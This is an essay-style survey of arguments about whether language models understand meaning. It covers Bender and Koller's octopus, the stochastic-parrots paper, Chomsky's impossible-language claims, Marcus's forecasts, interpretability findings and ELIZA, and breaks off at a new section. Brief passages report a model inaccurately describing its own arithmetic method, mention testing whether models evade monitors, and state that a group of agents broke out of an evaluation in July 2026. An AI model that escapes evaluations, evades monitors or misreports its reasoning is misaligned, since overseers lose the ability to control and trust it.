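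The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it falls back on something B often wrote, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough.

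Searle had granted that a program could handle form perfectly, but Bender and Koller did not. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it could not connect its words to the world. They were making a claim about performance as well as about minds, and experiments can provide evidence on the performance claim.

One of their supporting reasons is close to Descartes's. People constantly have new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up. Neither argument accounts for a learner that finds general patterns.

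Bender and Koller also used research on children to argue that people should not expect machines to learn meaning from form. Infants learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who played with them but not from television, and Dutch children who watched German programs did not learn German. But a child who watches television for a few years hears a tiny number of words compared with the trillions in an LLM's training data.

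### Three plus five

In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave their octopus's problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model released that year. In the prompt, a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he has only sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. Bender and Koller published the first five completions without selecting the best ones. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and described two more tests that they did not run.

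| Test | GPT-2, December 2019 | Leading models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Seven, six, ten, five, and once no number at all | Eight |
| Advise someone with only sticks whom a bear is chasing | Punch the bear and run to the store, or strap the sticks to your chest and run | Sensible advice, such as not running, looking large, and using the sticks as a last resort |
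| Work out what a Java program will output after training only on code | Not tested | Models usually get short programs right without running them, though their training is broader |
| Answer a question about a photograph after separate training on text and on photos | Not tested | Models do this well, but developers train them on images paired with text |

When Bender and Koller replaced the survivalist with the film character Crocodile Dundee, his advice was "Just hug it and die".

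Bender and Koller wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. OpenAI had already refuted this by the time they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, Brown and colleagues published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a pure language model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. Brown's team searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so it had not simply memorized the answers.

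Models also improved steadily at everyday questions. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) describes a retest in which the system gave far fewer absurd answers than it had two years earlier, and its remaining mistakes were subtler.

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches computing in Toronto, uses the octopus thought experiment in class. Guerzhoy (2024) suggests in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that Bender and Koller overlooked how a learner might build a theory of the world that explains its data. Early astronomers watched planets they could not touch or understand, and for centuries they patched bad theories with extra circles before adopting simpler and better ones. An octopus that preferred the simplest explanation of the messages might likewise arrive at a fair picture of the islands. Arithmetic would be an easy start, because only one simple rule fits a large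 number of sums. The analogy is weaker for coconuts, because astronomers could see the lights they were trying to explain, while the octopus cannot see coconuts.

One defense of Bender and Koller's forecast comes from Julian Michael's 2020 post *To Dissect an Octopus*, which calls the coconut and the bear "illustrative, not diagnostic". On that reading, a good answer about a bear does not prove that a system has learned meaning. This defends their thesis about meaning, but not their claim about any pure language model.

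The other defense is that today's chatbots, unlike the octopus, learn from more than form. Bender and Koller said that their argument does not cover systems trained on such things as images or examples that label one sentence as following from another. Developers now train models on pictures, on people's ratings of answers, and on whether code runs. This is a fair point, but it means that the 2020 argument is no reason to deny understanding to the models people use now. The original GPT-3, which could add, is a cleaner test of the argument because it learned only from text.

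Bender and Koller were right about many systems of their day. They cited a study of BERT, a Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When the researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, BERT's score fell to chance, because it had been relying on telltale words. Warnings like this led to better tests.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender took the argument further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper concerns the problems with ever larger models, including energy use, prejudice in the training text and data that nobody has examined. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability,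 without reference to meaning. The paper became famous partly because Google forced out Gebru and later fired Mitchell after a dispute over it.

The phrase combines a fact about models, that they sample their words from probabilities, with a judgment about what they lack. In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) gives a real example of such a parrot, a program that chooses each word by looking up which words followed the last few in a Spanish Bible. With one previous word, it writes nonsense. With three, the grammar is almost right but the passage still makes no sense. With ten, it copies the Bible word for word, because almost no sequence of ten words occurs twice.

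An LLM uses hundreds or thousands of previous words to choose the next one, yet it writes sentences that are in no book. It can do so because it represents similar words in similar ways and learns patterns more general than any sequence of words. Choosing at random among the likely words does not show that the probabilities came from shallow copying, since a person who knows what "sofa" and "couch" mean can also hesitate between them.

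In a later thought experiment of Bender's, someone who knows no Thai has unlimited time in a library full of Thai books. Bender holds that this person might learn to write convincing replies but could never learn what the words mean. In reply, Gómez-Rodríguez describes asking GPT-4 to keep track of an ice cube that someone puts in a glass of water, carries to the living room in a black box, and pours onto the floor with the water before taking the empty glass to the kitchen. GPT-4 answered that the ice was on the living room floor and would probably melt within twenty minutes. This is some evidence that the model keeps track of a situation, although a single answer cannot show how it does so.

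### Meaning as relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. Meaning therefore doesn't have to come from contact with objects. Many words, such as "unicorn" and "justice", refer to no physical object, and knowing what an uncle is consists largely of knowing how the idea relates to parents, brothers and children. On this view, finding out whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and knowing that it learned from text is not enough.

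This account works best for words like "uncle" and "seven". It is less satisfying for "red" or the smell of smoke, where a person seems to know something that no set of relations includes. An old objection is that a network of relations could fit more than one set of things, as a map without place names might fit two islands, though a more detailed map would fit fewer places.

Anders Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist in Copenhagen, used this idea against the octopus argument in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). Software can match words in two languages without a dictionary, because "dog" and "cat" relate to other English words roughly as their French equivalents relate to other French words. He thinks words also relate to each other roughly as the things they describe do, since people write about the world they live in. In text about colors, for example, "orange"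 is used more like "red" than like "blue", and orange also looks more like red than like blue. He conjectures that such statistics are enough to establish what words refer to.

Bender and Koller partly anticipated this. They wrote that a system that learned to translate as accurately from separate texts in each language as from translated examples would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. Turing described his critics as retreating in the same way, from claims about performance to claims about mind.

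However, Søgaard's method needs something to match the words with. An octopus could try to match A and B's talk of tides with the tides it feels, which is one of the exercises Guerzhoy sets his students. A model that has only received text has no perceptions to match. Søgaard therefore makes a plausible case that text contains most of the information needed for reference, but a weaker case that a text-only system refers to anything on its own.

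A language model's words may refer to things even if the model cannot identify those things itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words may refer in the same way, through their history of use among people. Bender and Koller could answer that Putnam intended to speak the common language, whereas a model intends nothing. The disagreement would then be about intentions rather than grounding.

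### Inside the networks

The most useful evidence has come from following Piantadosi and Hill's advice to look inside the models. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "C3" and "D4", without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or any human language. Gómez-Rodríguez reports that the trained network proposed legal moves more than 99 percent of the time.

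Li and colleagues next trained simple detectors to tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, and these were mostly right. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the network changed its moves to suit that position. It had learned something like a board from form alone, because this helped it predict the next move. Gómez-Rodríguez calls this strong evidence in a toy setting, since a board with 64 squares is much simpler than the world people write about.

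In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the network, activity associated with Texas appeared as an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced it with activity associated with California, the model answered Sacramento. A parrot repeating a familiar phrase would have no such step to change. But the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

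The same work shows that models can incorrectly describe how they reach an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, inserted it into the model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had inserted nothing.

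In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its report therefore depended partly on its internal state, not only on what people usually say in such conversations. The ability was unreliable, and Lindsey did not claim that it showed consciousness. When Chris Olah spoke about introspection at the Vatican, he was drawing on findings of this kind.

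Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such ability in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the same sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a closely similar model. These models were weaker than Claude, and the task was different, so both results may be right.

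None of this would have persuaded Searle. He held that a computer's symbols carry information only "in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters", and he could say that Li and his colleagues were the ones who read the activity as a board. That reply is hard to maintain for the altered position, because the change affected the network's moves whether or not anyone interpreted it. But he could add that a thermostat's state also affects what it does, and that this doesn't show it has beliefs. The evidence counts heavily against the parrot comparison but doesn't weaken Searle's room argument.

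### Two ways of explaining away a mind

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of arguing that LLMs have no mental states. One, the robustness strategy, is to cite the models' failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the best explanation is that she does not understand arithmetic. Critics reason the same way when a small change to a question makes a model fail.

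Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but warn that failures can have other causes. Models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". They receive text in fragments, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the error has more to do with how they take in the word than with counting. People also fail predictably. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's, yet nobody concludes that they cannot understand questions.

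The etiological strategy points to a system's causal history, as when someone says that a model only predicts the next word. The octopus and parrot arguments both rely on it. Grzankowski and colleagues find that neither strategy is decisive, partly because both tend to assume what they should prove. A comparison with evolution supports their view, since natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet human brains ended up able to do algebra.

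They argue that people may reasonably credit LLMs with mental states that presuppose little, such as knowledge and belief, unless there is evidence to the contrary. They advise more caution about conscious experience. They draw on Harnad's remark that someone who had written to a pen pal for a lifetime could infer that he had a mind without seeing him. Searle dismissed a similar point in 1980, saying that the question is what people attribute to one another when they attribute mental states, not how they know that others have them.

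A better reason for caution is that an LLM learned from an enormous number of letters written by people with minds, so it would write like one of them whether or not it had a mind itself. Its fluent letters are therefore weaker evidence of a mind than a stranger's would be. But this is a reason to examine the network, and what researchers have found there gives some support to the claim that LLMs know things.

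### What the critics claim now

Searle died in September 2025 without abandoning the argument. Its current defenders mostly claim that models do not understand, and put less weight on what models cannot do. Šekrst, for instance, contrasts a model that revises its answer with a student who makes a mistake and works out why. She holds that the model only adjusts statistical patterns, and that its reliance on web searches to check facts suggests it cannot evaluate information for itself. The point about searches is weak, since a careful doctor also looks up doses. Her main claim is Searle's, and better answers from the model would not count against it.

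Bender still makes claims about both meaning and practical harm. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text and warns against relying on them in medicine, law and education. It also dismisses talk of AI ending humanity. The warnings about false answers do not depend on the theory of meaning, since a doctor who relies on a false answer can harm a patient whether or not the model understands the word "dose". But the octopus argument cannot be used to predict how often such harm will happen, because it implied that text-only systems would fail at things they soon did well.

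Bender and Koller's narrower claim about reference still holds for a system that has received nothing but text. Such a system could give good advice about a bear but be unable to pick one out in a photograph. Models trained on pictures can pick out the bear, but whether they mean anything by their words remains in dispute. An AI agent can use language to get something done, as when it asks a colleague for a missing file and resumes its work when the file arrives. A functionalist may say that the agent has a communicative intent, while a follower of Searle will say that it only behaves as if it had one.

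## Linguists on what statistics cannot learn

Sixty years before Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that no computer could reliably translate a four-sentence story about a toy box. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, had worked on machine translation since 1951, when almost nobody else did. He thought colleagues who expected human-quality translation soon had misled themselves and their sponsors.

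### The box in the pen

In Bar-Hillel's story, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it in "the pen". English readers know at once that this is a playpen and hardly notice that the word could mean a writing tool. A computer translating into French has to choose between the two meanings, because French has a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let it choose correctly, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

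The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research, had suggested that a computer could determine the meaning of a word from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy. Enough context settles the meaning for a reader who already knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, but a computer doesn't know this. When colleagues proposed to give it such knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

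Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the work of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. He recommended that people edit the machine's drafts, and many translation agencies eventually worked this way. Dreyfus used the pen example in his 1965 paper, and the example held up well for about fifty years.

Current language models choose the playpen meaning, and they can also work out the facts about the chairs. They use the whole passage, much as Weaver proposed, together with what they learned from trillions of other words. Bar-Hillel was right that the choice depends on knowing how big things are, but he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey that contains his argument, has a section criticizing the "overestimation of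 statistics", but statistical training supplied the missing knowledge. Human translators still do better with much literature and with languages that have little text online.

### Councilmen and demonstrators

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a similar example in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader must be using knowledge of what councils and demonstrators tend to want.

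In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this, which he called Winograd schemas, as a replacement for the Turing test. A tester uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any shortcut that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearer noun, will be right only half the time. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance at a contest in 2016, but that Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019 and another team reached 90.1 percent that November. Both teams started from pretrained language models.

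Researchers disagree about what this proved. Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, cites such scores as a sign that models use language in a remarkably human way. Kocijan and colleagues, who include the psychologist Gary Marcus, concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense. Yet in 2020 the same five had written in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that the schemas in principle required "a deep understanding of the content of the text".

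This looks like the retreat Turing complained of, in which a test stops counting once a machine passes it, though the five had some excuse because others had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them, Ernest Davis, that the challenge would produce clever techniques for this one kind of puzzle but no understanding. In 2013 Charles Ortiz suggested also asking systems to explain their choices. Hofstadter's description fits the systems of 2019, which were trained on pronoun puzzles and could do little else.

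This description fits current models badly. They solve Winograd schemas without special practice and can explain why a council might fear violence, which is the kind of explanation Ortiz wanted. Many schemas and their answers are online, so a model may have been trained on them, but anyone can test it with new ones, which Davis found he could write at a rate of about three an hour.

### Larson's missing inference

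Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2021, seventeen months after the 90 percent result. He took his main argument from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished abduction, a guess at the best explanation of a particular fact, from deduction and induction. Someone who sees a wet street may guess that it has rained. If the next street is dry, she will think of a burst pipe instead. She cannot deduce this answer, and counting past wet streets would point to rain.

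Larson held that symbolic AI had automated deduction and that machine learning automates induction. He argued that ordinary conversation needs abduction, which nobody knew how to program. More data would only improve induction, so he concluded that the field was not on a path to general intelligence. He called the belief that such intelligence would inevitably arrive a myth, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

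Larson's argument assumes that a system which learns by induction can only do induction afterward. Programmers now routinely give a model an error message and ask what caused it, and the model often finds the cause, which is abduction by Larson's definition. Training on prediction can plausibly produce this ability, since a network will predict the last page of a detective story better if it can work out who did it. Larson was right that nobody had a theory of abduction. Engineers made a lot of progress without one, though they still cannot explain in detail how a network arrives at a good guess.

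### What a child could not have learned

Noam Chomsky questions how much a learner can get from examples. He has argued since the mid-twentieth century that children know more about their language than the sentences they hear could have taught them. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

The standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front. That works for short sentences but fails for one that Piantadosi uses, "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on how words group into phrases and not on their order. The argument then runs:

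1. Most of the sentences a child hears fit both rules.
2. Children settle on the rule about phrases and almost never try the simpler one.
3. So something in the child excludes the simpler rule.

Chomsky calls this inborn contribution universal grammar. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" has a similar form, because in it a finite record also fits more than one rule.

The last step is right in a weak sense, because a learner with no preferences would never choose between rules that fit the evidence equally well. But a preference can be inborn without being about grammar. A general preference for patterns that compress well, or for keeping related things close together, might be enough. Linguists also dispute the first step. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz reported in 2002 that sentences that distinguish the two rules are less rare than Chomsky had supposed.

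Piantadosi thinks language models "essentially lay this issue to rest", because their developers build in no grammar, yet ChatGPT formed the question about the accordion correctly in early 2023. Chomsky once objected that a child cannot set a billion values in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Piantadosi replies that the same arithmetic would rule out learning in the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, and that a single sentence can adjust many values at once.

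However, a large model is trained on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps tens of millions before starting school. Some textbooks presented it almost as a theorem that nobody could learn a language's grammar from examples without an inborn grammar. The models are counterexamples to that claim, but they do not show that children learn grammar from examples alone. Piantadosi accepts that it remains to be seen whether the models can succeed with the amount of text a child might encounter.

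### The essay in *The New York Times*

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) brought this theory to the general public in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published three months after ChatGPT's release. They contrasted the child, who builds a grammar from "minuscule data", with a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They inferred from this difference that language models have "ineradicable defects".

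Chomsky and colleagues argued that language models predict but cannot explain. For example, predicting that an apple will fall if someone lets it go is different from explaining that it would not have fallen without gravity. But models can produce statements about what would have happened without gravity, and proofs of open conjectures are hard to describe as mere prediction. Chomsky and colleagues also complained that a machine can learn that the earth is flat as readily as that it is round, but so can people if everyone they trust tells them it is flat.

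Their clearest forecast concerned the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. The three wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other, since such programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. A learner that matched surface patterns might reach this reading by analogy with "John ate an apple", which can be shortened to "John ate", meaning that he ate something or other. They quoted a long exchange between Watumull and ChatGPT on another subject but did not report asking it about this sentence.

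Aaronson tested the sentence on ChatGPT and wrote in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that the model seemed to read it correctly. He disclosed that he was on leave at OpenAI at the time. Anyone can repeat the test, and current models also explain the grammar behind the answer. The example was well chosen, because a learner that relied on surface analogy would get it wrong. The correct answer is therefore evidence that ChatGPT was not that kind of learner.

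### Impossible languages

Another testable claim by Chomsky and colleagues is that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it as a mother tongue. The usual candidates have rules that count words, such as a rule that "not" always comes fourth in the sentence. In real languages, such rules are thought to depend on phrases instead. If a machine learned both kinds equally well, Chomsky would conclude that it lacks whatever guides a child's language learning.

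Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the first extensive test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They made artificial languages by altering every sentence in BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words. In some languages they shuffled the word fragments, either at random or by a fixed scheme. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence, or moved a marker for the verb's ending to four words after the verb. They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters, from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting points.

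Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely fragments a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity was highest for random shuffles and lowest for ordinary English. The reversed languages came much closer to English, and the languages with displaced verb endings hardly differed from it. The researchers therefore checked the probability the models gave to the verb marker itself. The models had learned to predict the marker when it came four words late, but less reliably than when it came directly after the verb.

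This contradicts "equal facility", at least for GPT-2, but it also shows that the network can learn a rule based on counting. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language (2025)* makes the same point and argues that the languages the models learned poorly were complex or random. Chomsky's argument requires the models to learn unnatural languages that are orderly, not random, and they did learn some orderly ones.

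The most careful result in Chomsky's favor comes from *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). They used the same network and method but started from nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and altered each in six ways. That gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible version of it. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences made it harder in only two.

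Ziv and colleagues prepared their text differently from Kallini's team and skipped the warm-up phase that team had used at the start of training. They concede that these choices might explain the different result, but reasonably reply that a real preference for human languages should survive such changes. Their own count also has a weakness, because it gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

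Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested a rule that puts the word "not" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the beginning of one with an even number. With 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final error was about twice as high on this language as on English. With BabyLM, the error was slightly lower than for English (2.73 against 2.81). Reversed English was harder than English in both cases, which conflicts with Ziv's finding. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed little difference between the languages. Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language and say that their results need repeating.

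GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on an altered language than on its ordinary English counterpart.

| Alteration to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order in every sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
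| Order fixed by the length of the sentence | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-numbered fragments first, then odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Reversed from a random point onward | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The gap shrinks toward zero for orderly alterations, as one would expect from Chomsky's claim. It persists for random order, and among the Qwen models it grew slightly with size. Jia and colleagues take their results as closer to the theorists' view than to Kallini's. But the large models they used, Llama and Qwen, had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they could treat the altered English as a code for a language they had already learned, much as an adult can learn to read English backward without acquiring a backward language as an infant would.

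### What the tests can show

Kallini's team suspects that GPT-2 favors real languages because it more easily learns patterns in which related words are close together. This would explain why random shuffles are hard to learn and why reversal is often easy, since neighboring words stay together in a reversed sentence. If so, the networks share one human bias and lack others that Chomsky thinks are inborn.

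It is also unsurprising that they have some. As *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out, engineers designed these networks to learn human languages. They kept the designs that worked, much as evolution did with brains.

The evidence from humans is also uncertain. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS! (2026)*, a reply by coauthors of Kallini's, cites a 2003 experiment in which adults learned a version of Italian with impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. But brain scans showed that an area important for grammar became less active with the impossible rules. A defender of Chomsky can say that the adults were solving puzzles, not acquiring a language. Nobody can settle this by raising a child on an impossible language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language (2025)* adds that the field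 has no agreed measure of how impossible a language is, so strong claims on either side are premature.

Chomsky's claim about impossible languages has therefore held up better than the sentence about John. If large models do learn orderly impossible languages almost as easily as real ones, they are poor models of how children learn, which would matter a great deal to linguists. It would not make the models any worse at English, since a system can learn more languages than people can and still learn theirs. To support its forecast of permanent defects, the essay needed to show that the models would be worse at English, but it argued only that they are poor models of how children learn.

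### Gary Marcus's forecasts

Marcus brought a milder form of this nativism into arguments about AI. At MIT he studied with Steven Pinker, whose popular books defended the idea of an inborn language instinct, and researched why children say "goed" and "breaked". These errors suggested that children use a rule for the past tense and don't only copy what they hear. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants then distinguished that pattern from others even when all the syllables were new. Marcus concluded that infants can represent a rule that applies to any syllable.

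In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks of the time could not learn a general rule and apply it to cases unlike their training examples. Suppose a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it will still put a 0 at the end, because every training example ended that way. A person would see that the task is to copy. Marcus wanted AI to combine neural networks with symbolic rules and to start with more built-in structure.

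He has made more dated forecasts than most critics, so it is possible to keep score.

| When | Forecast | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Deep learning is a better ladder, but a better ladder may not reach the moon. | Networks went much further than he expected. Whether they will reach AGI is open. |
| January 2018 | Deep learning may be approaching a wall. | GPT-3 appeared two years later, and progress sped up. |
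| March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall." | ChatGPT came out in November of that year and GPT-4 the following March. |
| May 2022 | In 2029 AI will still fail at five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing long bug-free programs, and turning written proofs into a form computers can check. | AI now does the last for very difficult proofs. No robot can cook in any kitchen. Models often manage the other three, but not reliably. |
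| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still be reckless and make things up. | Correct, and still true of its successors to a lesser degree. |
| December 2022 | In 2023, people will publicly link a death to a chatbot. | A Belgian newspaper reported a suicide after long chatbot conversations in March 2023, though the cause is hard to establish. |
| December 2024 | By the end of 2027, AI will manage fewer than eight of ten hard tasks, including a Pulitzer-quality book and a Nobel-quality discovery. | Undecided. |

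Marcus usually predicted correctly how the next model would go wrong but misjudged what the next few models would be able to do. His defenders say that the "wall" meant reliability, and models do still fail in odd places. But his titles and their timing led readers to expect a slowdown, and none came.

Piantadosi also objects to Marcus's comparison of language models with phone autocomplete, a comparison that has the same weakness as the one with parrots. He asked ChatGPT for a story about an ant sinking an aircraft carrier and got a coherent one. A search for its opening found no match online.

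Marcus deserves more credit for his remedy than for his timing. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 came from a neural network working within Lean's symbolic rules, which is close to the combination he recommended. The transformer's attention mechanism can also copy whatever stands in a given position, even something new, which older networks could not do. Marcus also recommended building in inborn concepts, such as objects and causes, but the models learned a good deal about both without this.

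### Amoral machines and regulation

The essay by Chomsky and colleagues ends with a moral criticism of ChatGPT. Watumull asked it whether it would be right to make Mars habitable, and it listed arguments on both sides. When he pressed for its own view, it replied that as an AI it had none. The three saw in this "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". Aaronson offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to take sides because customers would complain if it did. The answer is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can reason through a moral question. Models with different training do offer opinions when asked, though whether they hold those opinions is a separate question about their minds.

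Chomsky and colleagues still described a real difficulty. They wrote that these systems either produce too much, endorsing ethical and unethical decisions alike, or too little, not committing to anything. Alignment researchers know both failures well, and training has reduced but not eliminated them. The three thought the systems would not find a balance because they have no principles to reason from. They worried that the technology would "debase our ethics", but did not discuss anyone losing control of it. Machines without principles would be a reason for alarm if they could also write software and act on their own. The essay ends by advising readers to laugh or cry at the systems' popularity, which makes sense only if the systems can't do much.

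Marcus agreed that language models were unreliable and thought this made them dangerous, because companies were releasing them to millions of people. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and argued that the risks did not depend on anyone achieving AGI. In May he testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside OpenAI's Sam Altman. He asked for a safety review before a system's wide release, comparable to the review of new drugs, an agency that could monitor systems afterward and recall them, and an international body.

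Someone can consistently call a technology overhyped and want to regulate it, though critics sometimes see a contradiction. Governments regulate many products that do not work as advertised, including medicines. A machine does not need great intelligence to cause the harms Marcus stressed, such as false medical advice and cheap disinformation.

A review before release would be useful even if his forecasts were wrong, because inspectors could test whether a model evades its monitors as well as whether it invents drug doses. But his forecasts could affect what they tested for. In 2023 he regarded takeover by a superintelligent machine as a distant concern. A regulator who agreed would have had little reason to test whether a group of agents could break out of an evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

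## Humanists on what machines should not be allowed to do

A safety review like the one Marcus proposed would approve any system that worked well enough. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, thought people should keep computers out of some kinds of work no matter how well they did it. He came to this view partly by watching how people behaved with ELIZA.

### How ELIZA worked

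ELIZA searched each sentence a user typed for keywords on a list. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for reassembling the pieces. One template looked for "you" followed somewhere by "me", so it split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule then put the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have treated a nonsense verb the same way, because it had no information about what verbs mean.

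DOCTOR, ELIZA's best-known set of rules, imitated a therapist who follows Carl Rogers and lets clients do most of the talking. In the published sample, a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, and ELIZA replied "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Near the end, when prompted for what else came to mind when she thought of her father, she typed "Bullies." The program found no keyword in that answer, so it went back to her earlier remark and produced a question about whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come, which reads like a shrewd guess about the men in her life.

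Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he had the program imitate a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose and credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would think "I could have written that" and stop finding the program intelligent.

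### The secretary and the psychiatrists

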